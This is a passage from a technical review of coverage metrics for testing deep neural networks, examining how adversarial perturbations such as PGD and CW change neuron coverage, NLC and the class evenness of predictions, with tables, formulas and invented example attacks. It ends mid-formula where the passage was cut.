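Pei and colleagues measured how much the sets of neurons activated by different inputs overlap in LeNet-5, a small digit-recognition network with 268 neurons by their count. They sampled 100 pairs of MNIST images showing the same digit and 100 showing different digits. The last two columns below follow from their averages, since the number of neurons a pair activates is the sum of the two images' counts minus the number they share.

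| Pair of images | Active neurons per image | Shared by the pair | Reached by the pair | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same digit | 84.1 | 74.2 | 94.0 | 35% |
| Different digits | 83.6 | 45.9 | 121.3 | 45% |

A second image activates about 10 new neurons if it shows the same digit as the first, and about 38 if it shows a different one. A test suite that loses classes should therefore lose coverage. The activation threshold for these counts must have been fairly low, because at a threshold of 0.75, ten random images covered no more than 33% of the neurons in any MNIST network that Pei and colleagues tested.

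These pairs differ in what the images show, whereas class concentration changes what the network predicts. If an attack makes LeNet-5 label a 4 as an 8, the image still has the strokes of a 4, and neurons in the early layers may respond to it much as before. A real 8 and a 4 mistaken for an 8 would then together activate between 94 and 121 neurons. The perturbation can also activate neurons that neither original image did. If it activates 27 of them, this offsets even the largest loss in the table, and the pair's coverage stays the same even though the network now predicts the same class for both images.

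### Adding perturbed inputs or replacing the originals

Adding inputs to a suite, perturbed or not, can never lower neuron coverage, but it can lower class diversity. Suppose a tester has 100 images of digits, with ten predictions in each class, and adds a perturbed copy of each image. If the network labels all the copies as 8, evenness over the combined suite drops from 1 to 0.73, while coverage stays the same or rises. A rise in coverage after adding adversarial inputs shows only that they activated at least one neuron the original suite had not.

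Replacing the original images with their perturbed copies is a fairer comparison because coverage can then rise or fall. Pei and colleagues compared equal numbers of ordinary images, adversarial images and images generated by their tool, DeepXplore. On average, DeepXplore's images covered 34.4% more neurons than the ordinary images and 33.2% more than the adversarial ones. The ordinary and adversarial images must therefore have covered almost the same number of neurons.

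Coverage can also reach its maximum before testing starts. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2021) reports that the CIFAR-10 training images alone activate every neuron of a ResNet at a threshold of 0.2. Perturbed inputs therefore cannot raise that score, even if they change the predictions.

### The successors of neuron coverage

Three of the later metrics start by recording each neuron's lowest and highest output on the training data. K-multisection coverage divides that range into $k$ equal sections and counts the sections that at least one test input reaches. Boundary coverage counts departures from the range in either direction, and strong-activation coverage counts only those above it. If $U$ is the set of neurons that some input pushes above their highest training output, and $L$ the set that some input pushes below their lowest, then for a network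 with $|N|$ neurons

$$\mathrm{KMNC} = \frac{\text{sections reached}}{k\,|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{NBC} = \frac{|U|+|L|}{2\,|N|}, \qquad \mathrm{SNAC} = \frac{|U|}{|N|}$$

If a neuron's training outputs ranged from 0 to 10 and $k = 10$, test outputs of 3.2, 3.9 and 7.5 reach two of its ten sections. An output of 14 reaches none of them, but it adds the neuron to $U$, which raises the other two metrics.

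Top-k coverage is the share of neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for at least one input. It depends only on how activations rank within each layer, so a perturbation that doubles every activation in a layer does not change it.

To compute surprise coverage, a tester scores each input by how far its activation pattern lies from those of the training data. The score can be an estimated likelihood, a ratio of distances, or the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between activations. The tester then divides the range of scores into buckets and counts those that contain at least one input. A test suite therefore gets higher coverage when its inputs' scores vary, and would fill only one bucket if all its inputs were equally far from the training data.

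Yuan and colleagues proposed Neural Coverage (NLC), which drops the counting of discrete events. It measures how much the neurons in each layer vary over the suite, and how much they vary together:

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sum_l \frac{1}{m_l^2} \sum_{i,j} \big|\mathrm{cov}_l(i,j)\big|$$

Here $m_l$ is the number of neurons in layer $l$, and $\mathrm{cov}_l(i,j)$ is the covariance between the outputs of neurons $i$ and $j$. When $i = j$, this is the neuron's variance.

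NLC responds to how evenly the classes are spread as well as to which ones are present. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 for every image of class A and 10 for every image of class B. Its variance is 25 if the classes are equally common, 9 if only a tenth of the images are Bs, and 0 if there are no Bs. Neuron coverage would be the same in the first two cases, because a single B is enough to activate the neuron. But NLC also grows with the square of the activations. If a perturbation doubles the neuron's output for Bs to 20 and cuts their share of the images from half to a tenth, the variance still rises from 25 to 36.

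The table gives the response that each definition leads one to expect.

| Metric | Suite loses classes | Unusually large activations | More inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage | Falls | Can rise or fall | Rises until saturated |
| K-multisection | Falls | No response outside the training range | Rises until saturated |
| Boundary | Little response | Rises, also for unusually low outputs | Rises if new inputs leave the range |
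| Strong-activation | Little response | Rises | Rises if new inputs leave the range |
| Top-k | Falls | Responds only if ranks change | Rises until saturated |
| Surprise | Little response | Usually rises | Rises as new buckets fill |
| NLC | Falls | Rises with the square | Little response |

Neuron coverage can fall because each layer's outputs are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If four neurons output 0, 4, 6 and 8, three of them exceed a threshold of 0.4 after rescaling. If an attack then raises the 8 to 40, the rescaled values of the middle two drop to 0.1 and 0.15, and only one neuron still counts as active.

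### Fewer classes against fewer inputs

Yuan and colleagues tested the responses to classes and inputs separately on BigGAN, a network that generates an image of whatever class the user requests. The experiment has an unusually clean design, because the suite with a tenth of the classes is the same size as the suite with a tenth of the inputs per class. These are the results for the version trained on CIFAR-10:

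| Metric | Ten classes, 32,000 inputs | Ten classes, 3,200 inputs | One class, 3,200 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 86.7% | 79.7% | 76.9% |
| K-multisection (k = 100) | 21.5% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Boundary | 0.22% | 0.04% | 0.10% |
| Top-k (k = 10) | 62.6% | 48.3% | 45.1% |
| Surprise (likelihood version, buckets) | 216 | 136 | 122 |
| NLC | 1,052 | 654 | 179 |

Removing nine-tenths of the inputs lowered neuron coverage by 7 percentage points, while removing nine of the ten classes and keeping the number of inputs constant lowered it by less than 3. The gap between one class and several was about 10 points for a single pair of digits in LeNet-5, so it seems to shrink as the test suite grows, although the networks are very different. A tester relying on neuron coverage could easily miss a complete loss of class diversity.

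Removing the nine classes lowered NLC by 73%, a far clearer signal. Changing only the number of inputs also lowered it by 38%, though a variance should not, on average, depend on sample size. This is probably because Yuan and colleagues update NLC only when a new input would raise it, so more inputs give it more chances to rise.

BigGAN is a generator, and the tester chooses its classes. For classifiers, the most relevant evidence comes from Yan and colleagues (2024), as summarised in a survey by Guo and colleagues. Yan and colleagues built test suites of equal size from different numbers of input classes. Neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage rose with the number of classes, especially when there were few, while surprise coverage and boundary coverage had only a limited correlation with it. Guo and colleagues add that a second 2024 study, by Wang and colleagues, found much the same,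 and that the earlier metrics do not respond well to both errors and diversity.

### What happens when perturbed images replace test images

Yuan and colleagues also measured how much coverage the CIFAR-10 test images, and adversarial versions of them, each add to that of the training images. They made the adversarial versions with PGD attacks, which succeeded more than 98% of the time. For ResNet-50, the added coverage was as follows.

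| Metric | Original test images | After PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75) | 2.15 points | 0.41 points |
| K-multisection (k = 100) | 8.52 points | 0 |
| Boundary | 0 | 9.17 points |
| Strong-activation | 0 | 13.04 points |
| Top-k (k = 10) | 0.38 points | 0.16 points |
| Surprise (distance-ratio version) | 146 buckets | 590 buckets |
| NLC | 1.03 | 8.60 |

Each of the seven metrics moved in the same direction on VGG16 and MobileNetV2 as on the first network. The attack lowers three of the scores and raises four, so a tester could report either a decrease or an increase by choosing the metric.

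PGD pushed 13% of the neurons in ResNet-50 above their highest training outputs, yet it increased neuron coverage less than ordinary images did. Most of those neurons were presumably already active. A strong perturbation can make up for missing classes only if it activates inactive neurons, and maximising the loss doesn't specifically require that. Harel-Canada and colleagues had to add a term to the attack to achieve it.

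These changes in coverage probably have little to do with class concentration. Yuan and colleagues report that the wrong predictions in their main adversarial suites, made from training images, were spread evenly across all the classes. If the same is true of the suites made from test images, class diversity hardly changed while neuron coverage fell and NLC rose more than eightfold.

The zero for k-multisection coverage is hard to explain. Adversarial images push many outputs out of range, where this metric does not count them, but one would expect at least a few of the other outputs to reach new sections. Plain noise had that effect when Yuan and colleagues took 100 random test images and added noise of up to 0.1 per pixel to make 10,000 noisy copies. On ResNet-50, the copies added 27 points of k-multisection coverage, three times as much as 10,000 different photographs. Of the metrics they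 tried, only NLC consistently ranked the varied photographs above the copies. The 100 images would normally include all ten classes, so this experiment tests input diversity while keeping class diversity roughly constant.

### Perturbations that leave the prediction alone

A high coverage score on an adversarial suite could come from the misclassifications in it or from the perturbation alone. To find out which, Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with PGD or CW while keeping every prediction the same. The perturbed suite is a useful control because its class diversity is unchanged. They argued that it should add some coverage, because its images vary, but less than the full test set, which is ten times larger and contains misclassified images.

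Only NLC met this expectation in every case. On ResNet-50, the PGD suite added 0.20 to NLC and the CW suite added 0.13, compared with 1.03 for the test set. The distance-ratio version of surprise coverage gained 463 buckets from the PGD suite and 146 from the test set. Boundary coverage gained 3.33 points from the CW suite and nothing from the test set. Yuan and colleagues conclude that surprise, boundary and strong-activation coverage respond to how much an input differs from the training data, and do not measure whether it reveals a fault.

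That conclusion is reasonable for surprise coverage under PGD and for the two boundary-type metrics under CW. Under PGD, however, the boundary-type metrics gained nothing from the prediction-preserving suite and gained 9 and 13 points from the suite that changed predictions. Their response accompanied the errors, or perhaps a larger perturbation. The experiment also did not include the same 1,000 images without perturbation as a baseline, so NLC could have scored lower than on the test set just because the suite was smaller.

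Yuan and colleagues then used the metrics to guide a test generator that blurs, rotates or otherwise alters images and keeps those that raise the score. This provides a rare measurement of how coverage guidance affects the spread of wrong predictions across classes. On CIFAR-10, the wrong predictions had a scaled entropy of 0.97 with NLC as the guide, 0.94 with neuron coverage and 0.75 with random alterations. (These values are impossible under the printed formula, which divides by the number of classes, so they are presumably destination evenness in the usual sense.) Coverage guidance did not skew the errors toward a few classes here. But the random baseline also kept alterations that the guided runs rejected as too severe, which alone could have made its errors less even.

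### The dispute over NLC

In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) criticise both NLC and the tests that favoured it. Their first objection is that adding inputs can lower the variance of a neuron's outputs. If two inputs give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two inputs with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, although the suite still contains the original two.

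Yuan and colleagues knew of this problem, so they update NLC only upwards. Kim and colleagues point out that the result then depends on the order of the inputs. NLC stays at 100 if the ±10 pair comes first, because the ±5 pair would lower it, but it rises from 25 to 62.5 if the ±5 pair comes first. When Kim and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times, the highest and lowest scores differed by 0.84% to 4.22% on CIFAR-10 and by 7.46% to 10.42% on ImageNet. These gaps are small compared with the eightfold rise under PGD, but they could easily hide a modest change in diversity. A tester can avoid this order dependence by computing the covariances over the whole suite at once and accepting that the score may fall.

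NLC also has no maximum, so testers cannot use it to decide when to stop. And because it adds up absolute covariances, different patterns of correlation with the same total get the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest using the determinant of the covariance matrix instead, which measures the volume that the activations fill, but they concede that this would not fix the other faults. It would also create a new problem for small test suites, because with 100 inputs and a layer of more than 99 neurons, the determinant is always 0.

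NLC adds up a score for each layer. The finding most relevant to class diversity is that the last layer supplied over 89% of the total in every case Kim and colleagues examined. That layer appears to be the logits, since Yuan and colleagues count 990 more neurons in each ImageNet classifier than in its CIFAR-10 counterpart, which is the difference between 1,000 classes and ten. If so, NLC mostly measures how much the class scores vary over the suite. This would explain why it drops when classes disappear and why it jumps under PGD, which raises the loss as far as it can and widens the gaps between logits in the process. It would also make NLC a roundabout way to measure class diversity, because a tester with access to the logits already has the predicted classes and can calculate evenness from them.

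Kim and colleagues argue more broadly that coverage differs from both diversity and the ability to detect faults, so nobody can validate a coverage metric by assuming that it must rank test suites by either. A suite made up entirely of rare corner cases could find many faults while leaving most ordinary behaviour untested, whereas a suite of ordinary cases could test most ordinary behaviour but find few faults.

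On diversity, they questioned the assumption that noisy copies of 100 images must be less diverse than the 10,000 originals. They compared average histograms of neuron activations using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The divergence between noisy copies of 100 random images and the full CIFAR-10 test set was only 0.00006. When the 100 images all came from one cluster of similar activations, it was 0.011, almost 200 times larger. Whether a suite padded with noisy copies resembles the original therefore depends heavily on which images are copied. However, two suites could have matching average histograms even if their individual inputs differed a great deal.

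To test fault detection, Kim and colleagues used 101 mutants, which are versions of a model with deliberate mistakes of the kind developers make. A test suite kills a mutant if it reveals the mistake. The CIFAR-10 test set killed 44, and a version with prediction-preserving perturbations killed 46. They suggest that such perturbations move inputs closer to the boundaries between classes, where a flawed model is more likely to behave differently.

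The result shows that these perturbed inputs have some value as tests. It is weaker as a rebuttal, because Kim and colleagues perturbed the original test set, whereas Yuan and colleagues perturbed 1,000 images and relied partly on the difference in size. The margin of two mutants out of 101 could also be due to chance. Both sides agree that the older metrics can rise without any new kind of error, and this affects perturbed suites.

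### Does coverage track faults or the quality of the model?

Li and colleagues (2019) were among the first to doubt that high coverage helps find faults. According to Guo and colleagues, Li's group found no significant correlation between neuron-based coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs. Li's group attributed the success of high-coverage test suites to the methods used to build them, which already target errors. The same confounding makes Harel-Canada and colleagues' correlations hard to interpret.

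Dong and colleagues (2020) compared coverage with model robustness. According to Guo and colleagues, the robustness measures included the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a model's output can change with its input, and the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a prediction. These measures correlated only weakly with coverage on the original test sets. But when Dong and colleagues compared models before and after retraining, coverage and robustness changed in similar ways, perhaps because of a shared cause such as the retraining.

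According to Yang and colleagues, Yan and colleagues (2020) set out to raise coverage by splitting the training data into parts and using DeepHunter to alter the images in each part at random. They kept the altered images that the model misclassified and that also increased coverage. They added these to the training data one part at a time, so each training set contained the previous one and had higher coverage. They then retrained the original model on each set and measured its accuracy under attack, its confidence in wrong answers and several other qualities. None of these improved steadily as coverage rose.

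Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result. This result is less damning than it sounds, because a measure can improve overall without improving at every step. They also ran a better test, in which they retrained some models on misclassified images that increased coverage and others on misclassified images that did not, then compared the two groups on 11 measures of quality. No difference was statistically significant, with p-values from 0.079 to 0.487. However, several of the p-values are identical, which suggests that each test compared only a handful of models and could have missed a moderate effect.

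Both retraining studies measure the coverage of training data. They show that coverage is a poor guide to which images will improve a model, but a suite that is useless for retraining can still be good at exposing faults. Yan and colleagues (2024) tested fault exposure more directly, using suites of equal size with different shares of adversarial images. Guo and colleagues report that surprise coverage rose with the share of adversarial images, while metrics based on the outputs of individual neurons did not. Some of that correlation may come from the perturbations themselves, since surprise coverage also responded to perturbations that caused no errors. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by studying natural errors, and they too found surprise coverage more informative than the neuron-based metrics.

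How coverage metrics respond to perturbed inputs remains an open question. Guo and colleagues counted 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing up to May 2025 and found no consensus on how to evaluate a coverage metric. They also say the effect of coverage guidance on test generation has not been explored enough. They cite a 2025 study by Zhou and colleagues, which found that correlations between coverage and errors changed with the size of the test suite, the dataset and the type of alteration. Most of the evidence also comes from small or old image classifiers, with LeNet appearing in 50 of the 89 papers Guo and colleagues surveyed. Kim and colleagues recommend judging metrics on real or deliberately introduced faults, but note that there is still no comprehensive benchmark of real faults.

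Researchers have paid less attention to class diversity than to faults. Guo and colleagues list six studies that varied the input classes, but only two that compared coverage with how evenly a model's predictions were spread across classes. One of those two is by Harel-Canada and colleagues.

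## How can a fall in diversity be told apart from a change in attack success?

To tell a fall in diversity from a change in attack success, a tester needs to know how many inputs changed class, which classes they left and which they entered. Evenness combines all of this in one number, so it can fall because more attacks succeed, because the successful ones move inputs into the same class, or because the suite was skewed before the attack.

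### Gains and losses

The earlier formula for the predicted shares $p_k$ mixed correct predictions with successful attacks, but it left out which classes the successfully attacked inputs came from. Suppose the model classified every input correctly before the attack, so that an input moves exactly when the attack on it succeeds. Let $o_k$ be the share of the original predictions in class $k$, and $l_k$ the share of the moved inputs that left class $k$. As before, $s$ is the attack success rate and $q_k$ the share of the moved inputs that arrived in class $k$. Then

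$$p_k = (o_k - s\,l_k) + s\,q_k = o_k + s\,(q_k - l_k)$$

In the middle expression, the bracket represents the inputs that stayed in the class, and $s\,q_k$ represents those that joined it. A class grows only if it gains more inputs than it loses. If the suite starts balanced, with all the $o_k$ equal, and the pattern of gains and losses stays the same as $s$ rises, the shares become steadily less equal and evenness falls, unless gains and losses cancel in every class.

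The suites in the next table are invented. Each has 100 images of digits. The first three suites have ten images of each digit, and the last has 64 images of the digit 8 and four of every other digit.

| Invented attack | Evenness before | Attack success | Evenness after | Destination evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: half of each digit's images move to the next digit | 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| B: half of each digit's images become 8s, and half of the 8s become 3s | 1 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.14 |
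| C: as B, but only a tenth of each digit's images move | 1 | 10% | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| D: as A, but on the skewed suite | 0.63 | 50% | 0.77 | 0.63 |

Attack success is 50% in both A and B, so evenness falls from 1 in A to 0.77 in B only because the errors go to different digits. B has 50 predictions of 8, ten of 3 and five of each other digit. Evenness falls almost as far from C to B, but 90% of the errors become 8s in both cases, so that fall is due entirely to B's higher success rate.

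D also ends at 0.77, although here the attack made the predictions more even. Its destination evenness of 0.63 is also a misleading sign of concentration, because 32 of the 50 moved images were 8s, which all became 9s. If each true digit counts equally, destination evenness is 1.

Unequal losses can also lower evenness. Suppose an attack turns every 0 into a 5, every 1 into a 6, and so on up to 4 into 9, but fails on 5 through 9. Each attacked digit is turned into a different digit, but only five predicted classes remain and evenness is 0.70.

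Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) showed in *CD-UAP* that success can differ this much between classes. They optimised a universal perturbation to fool a CIFAR-10 network on five chosen classes and spare the other five. Accuracy fell from 90.9% to 9.4% on the chosen classes, but only from 92.4% to 82.2% on the rest. The overall success rate was therefore about 54%, the average of 91% on the chosen classes and 18% on the rest.

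This selectivity was deliberate. When Zhang and colleagues optimised a perturbation on five CIFAR-100 classes without protecting the others, accuracy dropped by 63 percentage points on those five and by 54 on the other 95. But some classes were also much harder to attack than others. On one ImageNet network, a perturbation aimed at aircraft cut accuracy on aircraft by 69 points, while one aimed at space objects cut accuracy on those by only 20. A tester should therefore report attack success for each true class as well as overall.

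### How much of the fall is due to success?

Between a weak attack and a strong one, both the success rate and the classes that inputs move to may change. A tester can separate the two effects by keeping the weak attack's recorded gains and losses, putting the strong attack's success rate into the formula and calculating the resulting evenness. Going from C to B, this gives 0.77, so the change in success rate explains the whole fall in evenness. The method works as long as no class would have to lose more inputs than it has.

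There is sometimes more than one valid way to divide a drop in evenness between attack success and destinations. In another invented case, the weak attack moves 20% of each digit's images to the next digit, and the strong attack is B. If success rises to 50% first, evenness stays at 1, so the change in destinations accounts for the full drop of 0.23. If the destinations change first, evenness falls only to 0.95, and the rise in success accounts for the remaining 0.18. The results differ because a shared destination lowers evenness more when more inputs reach it, so it is most honest to report both.

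A simpler approach is to report the number of errors alongside their evenness, as Yuan and colleagues did when they used coverage metrics to guide a test generator. On CIFAR-10, guidance by NLC produced more errors than random alterations did (8,716 in 10,000 outputs, compared with 4,730), and the errors were more varied.

The other scores in that comparison can't be interpreted without the counts. Guidance by boundary coverage scored 0.91, but from only eight errors in four classes. Yuan and colleagues must have divided by the logarithm of the number of classes observed, because dividing by the logarithm of all ten classes would limit the score for four classes to 0.60 and gives about 0.55 here.

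### Do the published correlations reflect attack success?

If more successful attacks make predictions less even, then anything that correlates with success will tend to correlate with evenness in the opposite direction. This could explain many of the correlations between coverage and evenness that Harel-Canada and colleagues reported. They did not make this comparison themselves. It comes from setting two of their published tables side by side:

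| Network | Attack | Coverage threshold | Coverage and success | Coverage and evenness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNet10 | CW | 0 | −0.67 | 0.77 |
| FCNet10 | CW | 0.2 | 0.76 | −0.70 |
| FCNet10 | CW | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.76 |
| DenseNet-121 | CW | 0 | −0.83 | 0.79 |
| Conv1DNet | PGD | 0 | 0.58 | −0.57 |
| DAVE2 | PGD | 0.5 | −0.45 | 0.41 |
| ResNet-56 | CW | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| ResNet-56 | PGD | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

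In the first six rows, the correlations with success are close to the opposite of those with evenness. These rows include the study's only two strong positive correlations with success, 0.76 and 0.75, and the same suites have the two most negative correlations with evenness. All three strong positive correlations with evenness come from cases where coverage correlated negatively with success. Evidence for coverage on one quality may therefore be largely the same result as evidence against it on the other.

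ResNet-56 is a clear exception. At all four thresholds and under both attacks, its correlations with success and with evenness have the same sign.

Both correlations are defined for 52 of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold. They have opposite signs in 33 of these and the same sign in 17, and in the other two the correlation with success is zero. Across the 52 pairs, the two correlations are themselves correlated at −0.56. Excluding ResNet-56 would change this to −0.87, but a poor fit to the pattern is not a fair reason to exclude a network. The pairs are also far from independent, because the four thresholds reuse the same suites.

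The published figures also limit how success and evenness can be related. Write $r_{NS}$ for the correlation between coverage and success, $r_{NE}$ for coverage and evenness, and $r_{SE}$ for success and evenness. Three correlations calculated on the same suites must satisfy

$$r_{SE} \le r_{NS}\,r_{NE} + \sqrt{(1-r_{NS}^2)(1-r_{NE}^2)}$$

For DenseNet-121 under CW, this means $r_{SE}$ is at most −0.31, and for FCNet10 under CW at most −0.14. In these two cases, more successful suites must therefore have tended to have less even predictions. For Conv1DNet under PGD, the upper limit is 0.34, so $r_{SE}$ could be positive or negative.

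If $r_{SE}$ were known, a tester could estimate the correlation between coverage and evenness among suites with equal success:

$$r_{NE\cdot S} = \frac{r_{NE} - r_{NS}\,r_{SE}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{NS}^2)(1-r_{SE}^2)}}$$

For FCNet10 under CW at a threshold of 0.2, the result would be −0.06 if $r_{SE}$ were −0.9, and success would account for nearly all of the published −0.70. If $r_{SE}$ were −0.5, the result would be −0.57, and success would account for little of it. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not give $r_{SE}$, so we can't tell from the tables which case is right.

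Two other results come closer to holding success fixed. For Conv1DNet and DAVE2-N under CW, the correlation between coverage and success is undefined, most likely because success was identical in every suite. The correlation between coverage and evenness is defined, so both of those varied. At a threshold of 0, it is 0.39 for Conv1DNet and 0.66 for DAVE2-N, and at the higher thresholds it lies between −0.04 and 0.15 for both models. These results show no sign that higher coverage makes predictions less even when success is constant, but the attack settings still varied between suites.

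A proper test would compare coverage and evenness among suites with the same network, attack, strength, success rate and λ, the weight of the term that raises coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues published the data on individual suites that this test needs, but there are probably too few suites. Each pairing of network and attack has about 130, spread over seven values of λ and three strengths, which leaves about six for each combination before matching on success rate.

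A tester could isolate the effect of the coverage term by comparing suites that differ only in λ, the term's weight. Attack success will vary between the suites, so the tester can draw the same number of successful inputs from each and compare the classes the model assigns to them. Using equal sample sizes also keeps the small-sample bias equal.

### What each combination permits one to conclude

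The next table compares two attack settings on the same balanced suite, which the model classified correctly before the attack. A pattern of gains and losses is "more lopsided" if it would give lower evenness at the same success rate.

| Attack success | Evenness | What one can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Gains and losses became less lopsided |
| Rises | Flat | The same, unless evenness was 1 throughout |
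| Rises | Falls | Nothing yet, since more errors could be the whole reason |
| Flat | Rises | Gains and losses became less lopsided |
| Flat | Flat | No overall change, though individual confusions may differ |
| Flat | Falls | Gains and losses became more lopsided |
| Falls | Rises | Nothing yet, since fewer errors could be the whole reason |
| Falls | Flat | Gains and losses became more lopsided, unless evenness was 1 throughout |
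| Falls | Falls | Gains and losses became more lopsided, despite fewer errors |

Predicted classes can become more unevenly distributed because many images are misclassified as the same class, or because some true classes lose more images than others. Attack success rates for each true class will distinguish these causes. With only 100 images per suite, small changes may also be due to chance, especially if the two settings use different images.

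The last row may apply to the MNIST experiment in which 45% of predictions were for 8 and diversity reportedly fell as λ rose. If success also fell, as it did on average in the main study, the coverage term probably made the pattern more lopsided.

Coverage doesn't alter any of the nine conclusions, because the calculation does not use it. It can rise, stay flat or fall in each case, and what it adds depends on what evenness does:

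| | Coverage rises | Coverage flat | Coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evenness rises** | Fits the idea that coverage tracks diversity, but success may have fallen | The metric is saturated, or missed the gain | Coverage is a poor guide to diversity here |
| **Evenness flat** | More internal activity, with no narrowing of outputs | No overall change | Fewer predicted classes are an unlikely cause |
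| **Evenness falls** | More internal activity but a narrower range of outputs, which the coverage score alone would not reveal | The metric is saturated or insensitive, or new activity offsets the lost classes | Fits a loss of classes, though large activations can also lower neuron coverage |

Suppose a stronger attack raises success and coverage but lowers evenness. The rise in coverage does not reveal that the outputs are less evenly spread across classes, and the tester cannot tell whether the errors became more concentrated or only more numerous. If success had stayed flat, the same changes in evenness and coverage would show that the errors had become more concentrated.

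### Controls

Other comparisons can show why coverage or diversity changed. Researchers have used some of them, though mostly to study coverage rather than class diversity.

| Control | What it isolates | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise of equal size | The effect of the attack's direction, apart from the amount of change | Published for coverage |
| Prediction-preserving perturbations | The effect of perturbation when no input changes class | Published for coverage |
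| Suites matched in size and predicted classes | Coverage that neither the number of inputs nor the mix of predictions explains | Published for size and input classes; a proposal for predicted classes |
| Coverage reported by class | Whether a few classes supply most of the score | Published for clean images; a proposal for perturbed ones |
| Targeted attacks with evenly assigned destinations | The effect of errors that are spread out by design | A proposal, adapted from tests of attacks |
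| A range of strengths | Whether destinations change as success rises | Published, but rarely with predicted classes |

Random noise used as a control should be the same size as the attack. FGSM moves every pixel by ε, but noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε has a root-mean-square size of only 0.58ε, so adding or subtracting ε at random is a fairer match. Noise also tends to cause few errors, which alone keeps evenness high. To compare which classes the misclassified inputs end up in, a tester would have to increase the noise until it caused as many errors as the attack.

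*Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier. Neuron coverage rose only slightly faster with the adversarial ones, so most of the rise did not depend on the attack's direction. The study drew five images from each of the 1,000 classes but found adversarial examples for only 48% of them. Keeping only successful attacks can skew a test suite even when the original sample is balanced, because some classes are easier to attack than others.

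*Unraveling the Efficacy of Neuron Coverage Criteria on Testing Large Language Models* (2026) applied the noise control to three transformer architectures. It measured how much coverage rose when noisy or adversarial samples were added to the original ones. On BERT, an early language model, some metrics were already at or near 100%, so adversarial samples could add little or nothing. NLC in its original form did not rise under any condition, although it rose substantially under PGD on images.

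When perturbations preserve the model's predictions, $s$ is 0, so class diversity cannot explain any change in coverage. Yuan and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used such perturbations. The comparison should include the unperturbed images, and the perturbations should be as large as those of the successful attack. If their sizes differ, a difference between the two suites may only reflect perturbation size.

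The choice of starting images also matters. Yuan and colleagues made their main adversarial suites from training images, which they had already counted in the baseline, so any added coverage had to come from the perturbation and not from new image content.

Yuan and colleagues used the image generator BigGAN to compare test suites of 16,000 inputs each. Cutting the requested classes from ten to five lowered neuron coverage only from 84.9% to 82.9%, which suggests that neuron coverage is a weak signal of lost diversity. NLC fell by 64%. If a classifier's predictions narrowed from ten classes to five, evenness would drop from 1 to 0.70.

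The tester could also compare the attacked suite with unperturbed images matched to its predicted classes. For the invented attack B, the matched suite would have 50 images that the model labels 8, ten that it labels 3 and five for each other digit. But an attacked 4 still looks like a 4, so the tester also needs the original balanced suite. If the attacked suite's coverage differed from that of both, this would suggest that the perturbation or the errors affect coverage in a way that the class mix does not explain.

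Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone can safely rank unrelated suites. They suggest building a series of suites in which each contains the previous one, then measuring how sharply a metric changes. To adapt this to class diversity, a tester could add inputs from one new predicted class at each step. A parallel series would add the same number of inputs from classes already present, to show how much of the change is due to suite size.

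**Coverage by class.** Harel-Canada and colleagues measured coverage separately for each digit, but only on unperturbed images. On a perturbed suite, each class must contribute the same number of images, because coverage rises with the number of inputs. After attack B, that would mean comparing only five of the 50 images predicted as 8 with five from each other class. Yuan and colleagues mention that NLC could keep a separate covariance matrix for each class, which would also allow coverage to be measured by class.

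Kim and colleagues recommend a similar breakdown by layer. They warn that it may make two suites impossible to rank, since each can have higher coverage on a different layer. A breakdown by class would have the same problem.

Carlini and Wagner chose targets at random to evaluate their attack. To spread targets evenly in a coverage experiment, a tester could take nine images of each digit and aim each one at a different wrong digit. If all 90 attacks succeed, every digit loses nine images and gains nine, so evenness stays at 1. The suite then contains each possible confusion exactly once.

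Comparing a targeted attack with an untargeted one on the same images, at the same success rate and perturbation size, would show how the choice of target classes affects diversity. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so the tester has to check that the failed attacks do not all come from the same few pairs of source and target classes.

Studies often test several attack strengths but don't publish enough data to compare them. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) applied FGSM to MNIST at five values of ε from 0.01 to 0.30, but reported only the results for 0.30, citing lack of space. Harel-Canada and colleagues used three strengths for each attack, but combined them when calculating correlations. They printed a heatmap of true against predicted classes for the suite in which 45% became 8s. A table of this kind for each strength would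 provide all the data needed for the formula.

The range of ε should extend beyond the point at which every attack succeeds. Past that point, the success rate and the number of inputs lost from each class stay constant, because every input has already left its original class. Every prediction is then an error, so any further fall in evenness means that the errors have become more concentrated. In the three-class model described earlier, for example, success is 100% at both ε = 0.5 and ε = 1.5, but evenness falls from 0.63 to 0.

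## Do generators trained or guided to attack lose diversity too, and can it be kept?

Generators trained or guided to attack can also lose diversity when their objective rewards only successful attacks. Several methods preserve some diversity but usually reduce attack success, and few studies have carefully measured both effects.

FGSM, PGD and CW solve a new optimisation problem for every input. A generator is a neural network that, once trained, produces perturbations or whole new inputs on demand. This makes it a convenient source of tests, but if it has learned to produce only a narrow range of outputs, the whole test suite will be narrow too.

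### Why a fooling loss permits a single solution

Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues (2017), in *NAG*, trained a generator of universal perturbations. It takes a list of ten random numbers, $z$, and returns a perturbation $G(z)$ that changes each pixel by at most 10/255 and can be added to any image. The classifier under attack stays fixed during training, while the generator's weights change to lower a fooling loss:

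$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c)$$

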